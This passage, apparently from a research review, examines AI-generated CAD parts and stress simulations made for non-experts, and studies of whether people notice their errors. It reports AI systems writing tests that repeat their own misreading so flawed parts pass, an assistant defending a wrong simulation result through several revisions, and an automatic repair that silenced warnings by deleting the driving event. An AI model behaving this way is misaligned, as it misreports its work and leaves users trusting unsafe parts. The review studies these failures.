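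*DrawScore* (2026) projects the part into engineering drawings, instead of shaded pictures, and compares them with drawings of the correct part, much as engineers check their work. A slot that takes up almost no volume still appears as complete lines in a drawing, so an error in it is easy to see. The method requires a drawing of the correct part, which a non-expert with a new idea doesn't have.

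### When the check repeats the mistake

All of these checks depend on how someone interprets the request. The second bracket test requires a depth of 40 mm, but the request could also mean 48 mm, as with the L-bracket in the study by Rodrigues and colleagues. If a model makes the part 48 mm deep and also writes the tests, they will probably require 48 mm. The part then passes every test, and a user who needed 40 mm sees only passing results.

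Several of the systems can repeat a misreading of the request in both the part and its checks. In the feedback experiment by Mallis and colleagues, one model wrote both the part and its tests. ReliCAD uses the same list to build and check the part, and it fills in missing dimensions itself, so a guess can become a requirement. More rounds of correction wouldn't fix a misreading, because the part already agrees with it.

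One remedy is to have a different model write the tests. Suppose each model misreads one request in ten, independently of the other. The part and the tests would both be wrong on only 1% of requests, compared with 10% when both are based on the same reading. The models would disagree on 18% of requests, and in half of those cases the tests would be wrong and the part right. A failed test would therefore be a reason to ask the user what they meant, rather than proof that the part is wrong. Real models' errors are probably less independent, since an ambiguous phrase is likely to mislead both.

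There is little direct evidence for separate checkers in CAD. Barkley and colleagues chose Opus as the judge so that Sonnet would not approve its own mistakes, but didn't test Sonnet as a judge for comparison. The better evidence comes from a human checker, an engineer in the study by Rodrigues and colleagues. Leaving out the L-bracket raised the engineer's agreement with the grading software from 83% to 94%. The engineer had read the L-bracket request differently from the software, and this difference identified it as the request that needed a clarifying question.

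Another option is to show users how the assistant has interpreted their request. ProCAD, the system in *Clarify Before You Draw*, writes a complete description after its questions, but passes it to the coding model rather than the user. CADTests also have plain-language descriptions. A description such as "The overall depth is 48 mm" could alert someone who has measured a 40 mm space. A requirement of exactly 24 edges, which appears in the tests for a three-step pedestal, would mean little to most people, so the assistant would have to choose what to show. Neither paper tested whether users notice errors in such descriptions.

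Libraries of standard parts can supply some dimensions that are missing from the conversation. When CRAFT recognises a component such as a motor or a screw, it looks up the specifications in NopSCADlib, a library of mechanical parts. Without the library, CRAFT's average IoU fell from 0.236 to 0.155, the largest drop from removing any element of the system. But all 468 test parts came from that same library, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Rafi and colleagues switched the lookup off for their two other sets of parts, so they have no evidence of how well it works elsewhere. Even a perfect library could supply the size of an M5 screw but not the positions of the threaded holes in the user's housing.

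## Simulation by non-specialists and its hidden errors

A part can have every hole in the right place and still bend under its load. Geometric checks can't predict this, so engineers use finite element analysis (FEA) to estimate the stress in a part before anyone makes it. AI assistants can now set up and run these simulations, so someone who could not have drawn the part can also get a stress plot that seems to show it is strong enough.

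### What a strength simulation needs

Suppose a user asks an assistant for an aluminium arm that sticks out from a wall and holds a 10 kg plant. The table compares this request with the inputs a strength simulation needs.

| Input | What the simulation needs | What the request provides |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | exact shape and dimensions | a general idea of the shape |
| Material | stiffness and strength of a particular alloy | "aluminium" |
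| Supports | which surfaces can't move, and in which directions | a wall |
| Loads | size, direction and position of every force | a weight of about 100 N, but not where it hangs |
| Mesh | size of the elements, smaller where stress changes quickly | nothing |
| Failure criterion | a limit on stress or bending, with a safety margin | "holds" |

Full engineering briefs leave much less unspecified. The briefs in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) contain tables of material properties, separate load cases with magnitudes, and pass/fail criteria with the derivation of each limit.

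An assistant may fill in details missing from a request without asking the user. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a request for a model of a cube under compression that did not specify the cube's size or stiffness, how far to compress it, or how to hold it in place. The language model immediately wrote a 193-line script for a cube with 10 mm edges and the stiffness of steel, compressed by 0.5 mm with its bottom face fixed in all directions.

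Given the same request, Lei and colleagues' own system first prompted the user for size, material, load, supports, units, gravity and the purpose of the analysis. One question was whether the bottom face should be free to spread sideways. A non-expert could easily give the cube's size but might not know the answer to that question or why it matters.

### An arm that is too thin

Suppose the arm is a flat bar 20 mm wide, fixed rigidly to the wall, with the plant hanging 100 mm out. The bending stress is greatest at the wall:

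stress = 6FL / (bt²)

F is the force, L is the distance from the wall to the load, b is the width of the bar and t is its thickness. With forces in newtons and lengths in millimetres, the result is in megapascals (MPa). The arm bends permanently if the stress exceeds the metal's yield strength, which is typically about 276 MPa for 6061-T6, a common aluminium alloy.

| Simulated arm | Stress at the wall | Share of yield strength |
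|---|---|---|
| 4 mm thick, load at 100 mm | 188 MPa | 68% |
| 3 mm thick, load at 100 mm | 333 MPa | 121% |
| 3 mm thick, load wrongly placed at 50 mm | 167 MPa | 60% |

If the assistant draws the arm 3 mm thick instead of 4 mm, the plant's weight will bend it. A correct simulation would reveal the error. But if the assistant also places the load halfway along the arm, the simulated stress is lower than it would be in the correct arm under the correct load, so the simulation doesn't reveal that the arm is too thin.

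A finer mesh would not help, because it would only bring the result closer to 167 MPa. Checking that the wall pushes back with 100 N would not help either, because it does so wherever the load hangs. Checking the turning effect at the wall would show the error, because the simulation would give 5,000 N mm instead of the correct 10,000 N mm.

Assuming the wrong material can hide the same fault. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) describes a system that may assume aluminium 7075-T6 when a user asks for an "aerospace bracket" without naming a material. This alloy typically yields at about 500 MPa, so the 3 mm arm would pass even with the load in the right place. If the user then made the bracket from 6061-T6, the arm would bend. The system records the assumption in its specification, but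 a user who thinks of aluminium as one material has little reason to question it.

The failure criterion is also a design decision. The safety factor is the yield strength divided by the greatest stress, and engineers often want it to be at least 2. The 4 mm arm has a safety factor of 1.5, so it would hold the plant but fail that requirement. A 5 mm arm would meet it, with a factor of 2.3.

### Errors in loads and supports

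Assistants seem to have more trouble with loads than with supports. In *VFEAgent* (2026), simulation scripts written by Qwen-3-Max and Grok-4 scored 0.69 for boundary conditions, which include the supports, and 0.37 for loads.

Lei and colleagues tested their system on six standard problems with known answers, running each three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated the simulation program Abaqus, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published result. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, stood in for a human engineer and reviewed the work at 134 points.

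The reviewer asked for corrections at 27 of those points. All of them concerned what the simulation was supposed to represent, such as the direction of a load, rather than how to operate Abaqus. A non-expert reviewer would be poorly equipped to ask for them.

One of the two failed runs produced no result. The other gave a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, swapping tension and compression. Neither the automatic checks nor the reviewer caught this error.

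### Simulations that run but are wrong

The MecEng benchmark, presented in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026), compares simulations written by language models with those by experts. It covers 84 kinds of mechanical system, including pendulums, cranks and simple vehicles. Most of the tasks concern how connected bodies move rather than whether they break, but they also depend on correct dimensions, supports and loads.

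For each task, software fills a written description with random values and gives the same values to the expert's script. The language model selects the components it needs from a list and then writes Python code for the simulator Exudyn. The software runs both scripts and makes several comparisons:

- whether the model's simulation runs to the end
- whether the bodies, joints and loads connect in the same way
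- whether the bodies move in the same way over time
- whether properties such as mass and stiffness match

The main results cover levels 1 and 2, which contain 50 kinds of rigid-body task. Each language model attempted 20 variations of each kind, or 1,000 tasks in all, with no chance to correct its code.

| Models, levels 1 and 2 | Did not run to the end | Ran but failed another check | Passed every check |
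|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the top eight open-weight models | 9.9% | 17.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 91.4% |

The top eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produced more hidden errors than obvious ones. Gerstmayr and colleagues describe 17.1% of tasks as producing simulations with physical errors that are hard to detect, but this figure also includes tasks in which the model left a necessary component out of its initial selection. In 12.6% of tasks, the simulation ran but the motion differed from the expert's.

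The stronger commercial models made fewer errors of both kinds, but almost all their remaining errors were hidden. When Claude Opus 4.8 failed, its simulation still ran to the end about 97% of the time, so a user of a strong model learns very little from seeing a simulation finish.

Level 3 is closer to designing a bracket, because the model has to create flexible parts, divide them into finite elements and assemble them. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 65.4% of these tasks and GPT-5.2 in 59.6%, while six open-weight models averaged 24.6%.

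One level 3 task involved a table whose coordinates started at the center of its tabletop. To stand the table on the floor, a model had to raise it by the height of the legs plus half the thickness of the tabletop. Many models left out the half thickness, so the feet ended up slightly below the floor.

These tasks are easier in one respect than a typical request from a non-expert, because the descriptions supply the values. This may be why loads accounted for only about 1% of the wrong properties in a closer analysis of five open-weight models. When Gerstmayr and colleagues examined the failures of the best commercial model, they found about as many human errors in the experts' tasks and reference scripts as the model makes on levels 1 and 2.

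### Passing its own tests

An assistant that can run and revise its code may correct some of these errors, but, as in CAD, it can also approve its own mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested newer models on 17 tasks that involved writing finite element code from detailed specifications. The best model succeeded in 87.1% of single attempts.

When it could run its code, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 77.1% chance of getting all three right.

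Hamdi and colleagues also studied 249 runs in which agents had submitted wrong code. The agents' tests covered too few cases in 73.1% of these runs, relied on generic consistency checks in 70.3%, and contained the same error as the code in 28.5%. Comparing the force at the wall with the weight of the plant would be a generic consistency check.

Using separate agents to write the code and the tests raised the chance of three correct attempts to 88.8%, while no other arrangement exceeded 78.8%. This supports using independent checkers, although Hamdi and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory.

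### Wrong physics with a convincing explanation

Asking an assistant to explain a suspicious result may not help. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He (2026) followed a researcher who used AI assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, on copper foil in a hot tube. The researcher had studied electrical engineering and could program, but had never used finite element software or taken a course in fluid mechanics or heat transfer. The assistants were OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6.

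When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, neither assistant produced one that reached a solution. Building it in six stages worked, but two kinds of hidden error appeared.

Chiang and He call the first a "false summit", a simulation that finishes and looks plausible but uses the wrong physics. Both assistants initially calculated the movement of methane without properly accounting for gas density, which fell to about a quarter of its initial value as the gas heated up. This made methane seem to disappear, as it would if graphene were growing. In one version, the error alone lowered the methane level to about 27% of its starting value.

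In "silent drift", a wrong value or assumption carries over from one stage to the next. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage covered the flow pattern but not the actual speed, so the error remained for another 13 prompts. The researcher could have caught it by calculating the speed from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube width.

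Claude defended a false result through three revisions of the simulation. The first version left out a factor that slows graphene growth as the graphene covers the copper. Claude explained the odd result by citing the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast gas moves.

After the missing factor was added, an upside-down formula for gas density made graphene cover the copper about 200 times too fast. Claude again said the result was reasonable. When the researcher questioned it further, Claude gave a more detailed version of the same argument, and then a different argument for the same conclusion. The simulation also passed some ordinary checks, with coverage staying between 0 and 100% and almost no error in the mass balance. Only a manual check of the equations revealed the faults.

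Chiang and He recommend tests that don't depend on the assistant's reasoning. For example, if the user switches off the chemical reactions, any remaining loss of methane must be an error. The bending formula can be such a test for the wall arm, as long as the user measures the distance to the plant instead of copying it from the simulation.

When the researcher added four rules from published research to the instructions, the number of prompts needed for the last stage fell from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. But the error that Claude persistently defended occurred in a version that included these rules.

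The study covers one manufacturing process, 71 prompts and one researcher, who also classified the failures. It shows how an assistant can defend a wrong result, but not how often this happens.

### What simulation feedback can correct

Simulation can also help an assistant improve a design. In Berger, Usama and colleagues' *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), one agent plans a part and another writes the CAD code. A third checks whether the part is connected and stays within the permitted space, and a fourth runs FEA and looks for areas that are too weak or unnecessarily strong. The agents have up to ten rounds to reach a safety factor between 2 and 5 while using as little material as possible.

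With this feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59%) reached the target range. When the researchers removed the physics-based tools and had the reviewing agents judge by images alone, 6 of 27 (22%) did. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 times.

Much of the improvement came from saving material. Without the tools, at least half of each model's designs were stronger than necessary, which is wasteful but not dangerous. A quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs were too weak, with or without the tools.

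Feedback did not reliably correct shape errors. The most common failures were parts that extended beyond the permitted space or were in disconnected pieces. The share of designs that exceeded the permitted space ranged from 8.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 85.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The system also could not detect a wrong load, because it treated the load cases it was given as correct. The researchers had prepared these cases with mechanical engineers. If a non-expert's load case put the plant at 50 mm instead of 100 mm, the system could thin the arm to about 3.3 mm and report a safety factor of 2. The real stress would be twice as high, so the arm would be about to bend permanently.

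Software can catch some input errors by comparing the simulation with the original request. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, do this for simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. They note that a check on permitted values can miss a plausible value assigned to the wrong region of rock. During development, an automatic repair removed warnings by deleting the event that drove the calculation, and the simulator then stopped without computing any time steps.

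The researchers made 80 attempts at two problems, in sets of 20. Giving the language model documentation and examples raised the number of structurally valid inputs from 5 out of 20 to all 20. But all 20 simulations met the full requirements only when conventional software also prepared the inputs using fixed rules.

### Expert-built templates or open-ended use

Engineers were arguing about simulation by non-specialists long before language models could run simulations. AIwire's *The Pros and Cons of Software Simplication* (2011) reports that some people feared simple software would put dangerous power in the wrong hands, while others objected to keeping software difficult just to exclude unqualified users.

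Critics worried about people who could operate the software but did not understand the method. According to Machine Design's *When Good Engineers Deliver Bad FEA*, an eager user with new software skills and a poor grasp of finite element analysis (FEA) is "probably the most dangerous". On its blog, Siemens, which sells simulation software, dismisses the "garbage in, garbage out" objection as technophobic, but agrees that results are meaningless if the setup is wrong.

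Many participants in the debate supported a compromise in which an expert builds a template for one type of product and others change only a few values. Ramsay (2016) called tools of this kind "laudable" if they follow sound rules for simulation, but warned that selling cheap general-purpose software to non-specialists could lead to "finite element malpractice". In a talk published by NAFEMS (2018), an association for engineering simulation, Actis said that attempts to promote finite element analysis among design engineers without expert training had been disappointing. He argued that these engineers could still do routine analyses with apps designed by experts.

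Both sides had interests to protect. Actis works for ESRD, a simulation software company, and such companies can sell expert-built apps. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that some specialists saw wider access as a threat to their jobs. Their warnings may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for evidence beyond their opinions.

An example in Digital Engineering 24/7's *Democratizing Simulation* shows how an expert can limit what users change. Hopper, an engineer who builds apps with the program COMSOL, fixes certain features of a heating cavity, such as the height of its tray, but lets designers choose the cavity's size and shape. In a similar template for the wall arm, an expert could fix the supports, the mesh and the failure criterion, and let users choose an alloy from a list and enter the distance from the wall to the hook. The template would not work for an arm with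 a diagonal brace until an expert extended it.

There is some evidence that templates work. In *Develop a Tool for Democratising Knowledge within Small and Medium Enterprises* (2026), a system that let non-experts adjust values in an expert's template produced results very similar to the expert's original analysis. But this was an easy test, because the template was based on that analysis. Users might also apply a template to a part it doesn't suit.

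Upadhyay and Reinhart combine five human-written simulation templates with a language model, which fills in a specification that determines which template to use. The model may also write code for unusual shapes, but it never writes the code that solves the equations. In a test with 15 requests, 9 specifications were valid on the first attempt and all 15 were valid after retries. The model extracted 97.1% of the values correctly, so a valid specification could still contain a wrong value.

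The system rejects physically impossible inputs, such as a negative stiffness or a part that nothing holds in place. A 100 N load at 50 mm is physically possible, so this check would not reveal that the plant actually hangs at 100 mm. Templates leave non-experts fewer decisions to make, but they still have to get those right.

*Diffusion of Designerly Finite Element Analysis* (Peterson, 2015) describes another approach, which Peterson tried in two projects at Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre. He added a simulation specialist to the design team. The team compared designs using simplified models, then checked the models with routine prototype tests.

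Some input errors affect a comparison between designs less than they affect a prediction of exact stress. Even with the plant wrongly placed at 50 mm, a simulation would correctly show that the stress in a 3 mm arm is 78% higher than in a 4 mm one. Hanging a 10 kg weight from a prototype would show that the 3 mm arm is too weak, which the simulation would not.

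## Experiments on whether people notice the errors

Researchers who build and test design assistants mostly leave the final check to a person. *OrthoLatentCAD* (2026) presents a system that turns hand-drawn views of a part into a CAD program, and identifies over-reliance on plausible output as the main risk of using it. The paper recommends that a designer verify the dimensions and constraints before anyone simulates or makes the part. Zou and colleagues likewise conclude from their tests of GPT-6 Astra that professional verification is still necessary. Hobbyists working at home usually have no professional to check a part, so the only review is their own.

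### Flaws that anyone can see

The most encouraging results come from InstructMesh, a tool that lets people without modelling skills repair generated meshes. To find out what needed repairing, Faruqi and colleagues collected 120 models from the 100 most popular designs on Thingiverse, a site for sharing 3D-printable designs. They gave a picture of each model to the generator Trellis, and two experts compared the results with the originals and sorted the flaws into nine kinds.

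| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous artifacts | bumps, extensions or loose pieces that don't belong | 65.8% |
| Missing openings | no hole, vent or space for contents | 48.6% |
| Hollowing errors | a solid region comes out hollow, or the reverse | 36.9% |
| Fused or duplicated features | details merge or appear twice | 27.0% |
| Wall thickness | walls are uneven or too thin | 20.7% |
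| Fused joints | hinges or axles can't turn | 13.5% |
| Broken or missing bridges | pieces that should connect don't | 10.8% |
| Topological errors | the surface has gaps or tears | 9.9% |
| Truncated features | part of the shape ends too early | 9.9% |

Of the 120 models, 94 had more than one kind of flaw. The percentages in the table work out to whole numbers of models only if the total is 111, so the researchers may have left out nine models when calculating them.

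Twelve students from non-technical subjects then tried the tool. None had any experience with CAD, 3D modelling or digital fabrication. Each student inspected the same five generated models, which had 13 flaws between them, and said aloud what was wrong. They then had up to ten minutes per model to make repairs. They painted over a faulty region and either described the change in words or set it with sliders.

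The students found 90.4% of the 156 flaws (13 per student) and repaired 89.7%. Extra lumps and missing openings were among the easiest to find, and gaps or tears in the surface were the hardest. The students were worse at noticing when a repair had failed. An independent expert judged 16 flaws to be unrepaired, and in 11 of those cases the student thought the repair had worked.

These results don't apply to errors like the 62 mm pitch circle or an unsuitable material, because the study dealt only with visible flaws. Anyone who has used a mug can see that a sealed lid is a mistake, but Faruqi and colleagues note that problems with tolerances or internal wall thickness may emerge only during slicing or after a failed print.

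The students also knew they were looking for flaws, and every model had at least one. A user whose assistant has just reported that a part is finished starts out expecting the part to be correct.

### Errors that take reasoning to find

People did much worse when they had to judge a method instead of a shape. For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and regularly used marketing data. None had professional experience in programming or data science. In eight tasks, a language model analysed 27 weeks of sales data for a hypothetical television company. Participants read a plain-language account of each method and result instead of the code. The researchers had checked that these accounts matched the code.

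A highlighted note on every task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the participants found none of the flaws consistently. Many flaws were each noticed by only one person, and some serious ones by nobody. (Virk and Liu report counts for individual flaws, which don't give an overall detection rate.) Most participants missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although the effect of holidays on sales is well known in marketing. When the AI had to maximise sales, it considered only values within the company's past range, and nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had.

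Participants were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions. This is a concern for design work, where the fault may be a load or a clearance that nobody mentioned.

In one of the flawed analyses, the AI was asked to optimise a price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, an error that resembles generating a part that doesn't match the request. Five of the ten participants noticed. Virk and Liu then showed 18 new people clearer versions of the analyses, using different formats for different tasks. Eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw when the AI's method appeared as separate steps, but only four of nine did when each step also came with two alternative methods. The groups were small, and people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws on four other tasks, so it is hard to say whether alternatives help.

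The study probably applies more to the assumptions behind a part than to its dimensions. A non-expert who reads that an assistant has "fixed the bottom face in all directions" can follow the words but can't tell whether the choice was right, much like a sales manager reading about mean squared error.

Wrong dimensions are easier to notice. Someone who asked for 60 mm and sees 62 mm can spot the mismatch without engineering knowledge, and can also try the printed part on the housing. The marketing participants had no comparable way to test an analysis. But a user can compare the numbers only if the pitch circle dimension appears on the screen, and half the participants missed the pricing flaw when the mismatch was in an ordinary paragraph.

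### Automation bias

People may also accept an answer because a machine produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In *Bias in the Loop*, one of the experiments the review cites, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports.

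Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. They counted only the last seven answers, four of which concerned wrong figures.

Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Some participants had to correct any figure they rejected, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus if they finished in the most accurate tenth.

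Requiring people to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one made them accept slightly more wrong figures. It also made them less likely to reject correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it. The Safety Report mentions the missed errors but not the drop in mistaken rejections.

Rejecting a good part wastes a few minutes, but accepting a bad one can waste material or cause an injury. Rejecting a part takes more effort than typing a number, because the user has to describe the fault, wait for a new version and check it again. The temptation to accept may therefore be stronger than in the experiment.

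The bonus made no clear difference. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This result held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain it. People who choose to design with an AI assistant are probably less sceptical than average.

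Participants caught some types of error much more often than others. The last column of the table suggests a rough CAD equivalent for each type, but the experiment did not test these equivalents.

| Error in the figure | Share caught | Possible equivalent in a part |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt, for example with two digits confused | 82% | a 62 mm circle where the request says 60 mm |
| From the wrong year or category in the table | about 77% | 60 mm used as the radius instead of the diameter |
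| Against the rules for which figures count | 31% | a hole that lets a bolt through where it should hold a thread |

The rules were in the instructions and at the bottom of every screen, but applying them took some understanding of the subject. Nearly a fifth of participants missed even the simplest errors. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation bias from that of the task's difficulty.

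Experience could correct excessive trust if people find out about the errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten diagrams from an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, and would earn 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

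These participants saw the results of the ten tasks, including the percentage of errors. Beck and colleagues' participants had to find the errors themselves, and starting with three wrong figures did not make them more careful. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but silent errors in CAD are more like the errors in Beck and colleagues' study. A user who never discovers that a bracket is too weak has no reason to trust the assistant less next time.

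### Trained designers choosing generated parts

Engineering training does not guarantee a good review either. Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, asked 20 people with mechanical engineering backgrounds to design a light, strong bracket for a ship's engine using Generative Design, an extension to Fusion. Users enter the loads, the areas that must stay clear and the possible materials, and the software computes about 20 candidate shapes. All the participants knew Fusion, but none had used the extension.

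Each designer chose three candidates that seemed feasible, and the researchers scored the best of them. That candidate earned one point each for passing a structural analysis, having the loads entered correctly, having a reasonable mass, leaving room for the bolts and staying within the permitted size.

Five designers worked without help. The other 15 had a voice assistant that they believed was an AI, though a person was typing its messages. In one group, the assistant only asked questions. In another, it offered a planning sheet, a drawing board for the forces and practical suggestions. In the third group, experts from Autodesk could help in any way except telling the designer what to do.

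| Support | Average score out of 5 | Passed structural analysis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Questions only | 4.0 | 4 of 5 |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 3.2 | 3 of 5 |
| Autodesk experts' own approach | 3.4 | 4 of 5 |

All five unsupported designers entered the loads incorrectly, then chose structurally unsound brackets. They had helped create the error, so it's not surprising that they missed it in the result. A non-expert who gives an assistant the wrong load is in the same position but has less training.

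The groups are too small to rank the three kinds of support. The people operating the voice assistant also knew the task's common mistakes and could compare the designer's screen with the written brief, so an automated assistant might not recognise a wrong load as reliably.

There is little evidence on how much better experts are than novices at reviewing generated parts. In *PR-CAD*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had both groups make parts with their text-to-CAD system. With a single request, experts succeeded 56% of the time and novices 31%. When they could ask for changes over several rounds, the rates rose to 100% and 81%. The rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 attempts. They also depend on both how well people describe a part and how well they notice what is wrong with it.

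Studies from other fields suggest that knowing the subject helps people notice errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field. Where other studies of this kind did find automation bias, it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, so the difference may be partly due to motivation, which a hobbyist repairing a shelf has even without expertise.

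### Dimensions, previews, questions and warnings

Showing users the right numbers may help them judge AI-generated designs. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 29 drone hobbyists and 127 engineering students to choose the best of several AI-generated drones for jobs such as monitoring wildfires. Participants saw an interactive 3D picture, performance figures with a chart, or both. Both groups chose best with only the figures and chart. Adding the picture generally made their choices worse, and fewer people picked drones with an unusual shape.

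The scoring favoured the numbers because the researchers defined the best drone with a formula based on hover time, lift and cost. The participants also received all the numbers that mattered. In CAD, someone has to decide which dimensions to show and may leave out the pitch circle. The dimensions also need to come from the finished solid rather than the sliders.

InstructMesh previews planned additions in green and removals in red. In a second study, Faruqi and colleagues had 12 other novices make repairs with these previews. Nearly all gave the previews the top rating on a seven-point scale for helping them decide whether to accept a change. These ratings don't measure how well the previews expose errors, and because every participant had the previews, the study can't show whether they improved people's decisions.

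*FabDreamer* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns pictures into layers for a laser cutter. Ten novices gave an early version's 3D preview an average of 4.9 out of 5, and all of them made designs that survived cutting and assembly. But three experts who reviewed the work pointed out that the software didn't check for loose pieces, details too thin to survive cutting, or real physical dimensions. The researchers then added a check for loose pieces and thin details before export, which explains what would happen to the object and leaves the decision to the user.

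An assistant's questions can lead people to errors they wouldn't have looked for. In Gmeiner and colleagues' study, one designer had reversed the loads and corrected them after the assistant asked which side of the bracket held the engine's weight. But the same designer later replaced a correct setting with a worse one when another question raised the possibility that the loads were wrong. The assistant also asked a different designer why the force and the support were on the same surface, but explaining the choice only made that designer more sure of it.

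The assistant that only asked questions sent each designer an average of about 24 messages, about six of which visibly led the designer to consider something new. The useful messages often made designers picture the real object. A non-expert with a caliper could answer "How far apart are the threaded holes in your housing?" but not "Are your boundary conditions correct?"

General warnings that the AI makes mistakes, with no instruction to measure a specific feature such as the pitch circle, have the weakest support. *Show Me How* (2025), a study of chatbot explanations for non-experts, reports that people who knew about the flaws of language models treated the answers more cautiously. It recommends warnings within the software but did not directly measure whether people relied on the chatbot too much. Virk and Liu's participants had a warning on every task and still missed serious flaws.

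### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how often non-experts notice a wrong dimension in a generated CAD part, and no published experiment appears to have done so. That detection rate largely determines how well a user's review protects against errors. In the tests by Rodrigues and colleagues, 18.3% of the valid parts that models marked as finished after a single answer were wrong. If users accepted every correct part and caught 90% of the wrong ones, about the rate at which the InstructMesh students found visible flaws, 2.2% of the accepted parts would be wrong. If users caught 31% of the wrong parts, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with the hardest type of error, 13.4% would be.

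A suitable experiment could use the bolted cover, with a real housing and a caliper on the table. Each participant would review five generated covers, one of them faulty, without knowing how many were wrong. The fault would vary between participants:

- a pitch circle of 62 mm instead of 60 mm
- one hole that stops halfway through
- holes of 5 mm instead of 5.5 mm, which leave the bolts no room
- a cover that matches the request, when the threads in the housing lie on a 62 mm circle

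Participants would either send each cover to the printer or return it to the assistant. They would earn money for each cover that fitted and lose some for each wasted print or unnecessary correction, so that neither accepting nor rejecting everything would pay.

The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four screens. The first would show a picture of the cover and the assistant's message that it was finished. The second would add a general warning. The third would instead list the cover's measured dimensions beside those in the request, and the fourth would ask for a measurement of the housing before allowing the user to print. Participants could find the first three faults from the list of dimensions, but they could find the last one only by measuring the housing.

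Two rates would be needed to compare the screens:

detection rate = faulty covers returned / all faulty covers

false-alarm rate = correct covers returned / all correct covers

A user who returned every cover would have a perfect detection rate but never get a part. Participants would also have to say why they returned a cover, because they might reject a faulty one for a reason unrelated to its fault.

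The researchers would need about 93 people per screen, or roughly 370 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% between two screens at the usual 5% significance level. An additional group of engineers could do the same task to provide the missing direct comparison with novices. Afterwards, the researchers could print the faulty covers that participants had accepted and ask those participants to bolt each one to the housing. If one hole was only half-depth, some people might decide that five bolts were enough.

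## What manufacture, inspection and accident reports show

If a user accepts the cover with the 62 mm pitch circle, the file goes to a printer, a machine shop or an online manufacturing service. Each runs some checks, but most of these test whether a machine can make the shape, not whether the shape is correct.

### What each check compares

A slicer checks a file against what the printer can do. Henn, Hauptmannl and Gardi (2025) call the slicer's review of a model "some basic assessment" in *Evaluating the printability of stl files with ML*. Slicers typically warn about gaps in the surface and about parts that don't fit in the printer. They also show a preview of the layers, where a careful user may notice that a very thin wall is missing. Many slicers automatically fill gaps with a guess at the missing surface.

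Toolpath software for milling machines compares the planned cuts with the CAD model. A simulation can show the tool cutting too deep, leaving material behind or hitting a clamp. If the holes in the model are in the wrong place, the comparison shows no error when they are drilled there, because the cuts match the model.

Online manufacturing services usually check a part's shape automatically against the limits of the chosen process before they accept an order. The manufacturing checks in the larger CADEngBench study are similar. Singh and colleagues require walls to be at least 1 mm thick, and holes to be at least 2 mm across and no deeper than eight times their diameter. They call these limits general screens and "not manufacturing certification". The cover passes all three checks with either pitch circle. The 3 mm aluminium arm that bends under the weight of a plant also passes, because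 it is three times as thick as the minimum.

First-article inspection is the most thorough of the checks. AS9102, the aerospace industry's standard for it, covers the material and processes such as heat treatment as well as the dimensions. However, the inspection does not check whether the drawing or model that defines the part is correct.

The table applies the checks to five faults. Its entries follow from what each check compares, and are not measured detection rates.

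| Fault | Slicer or toolpath software | Service's automatic review | Inspection against the same model | Inspection against a correct separate drawing | Trial assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
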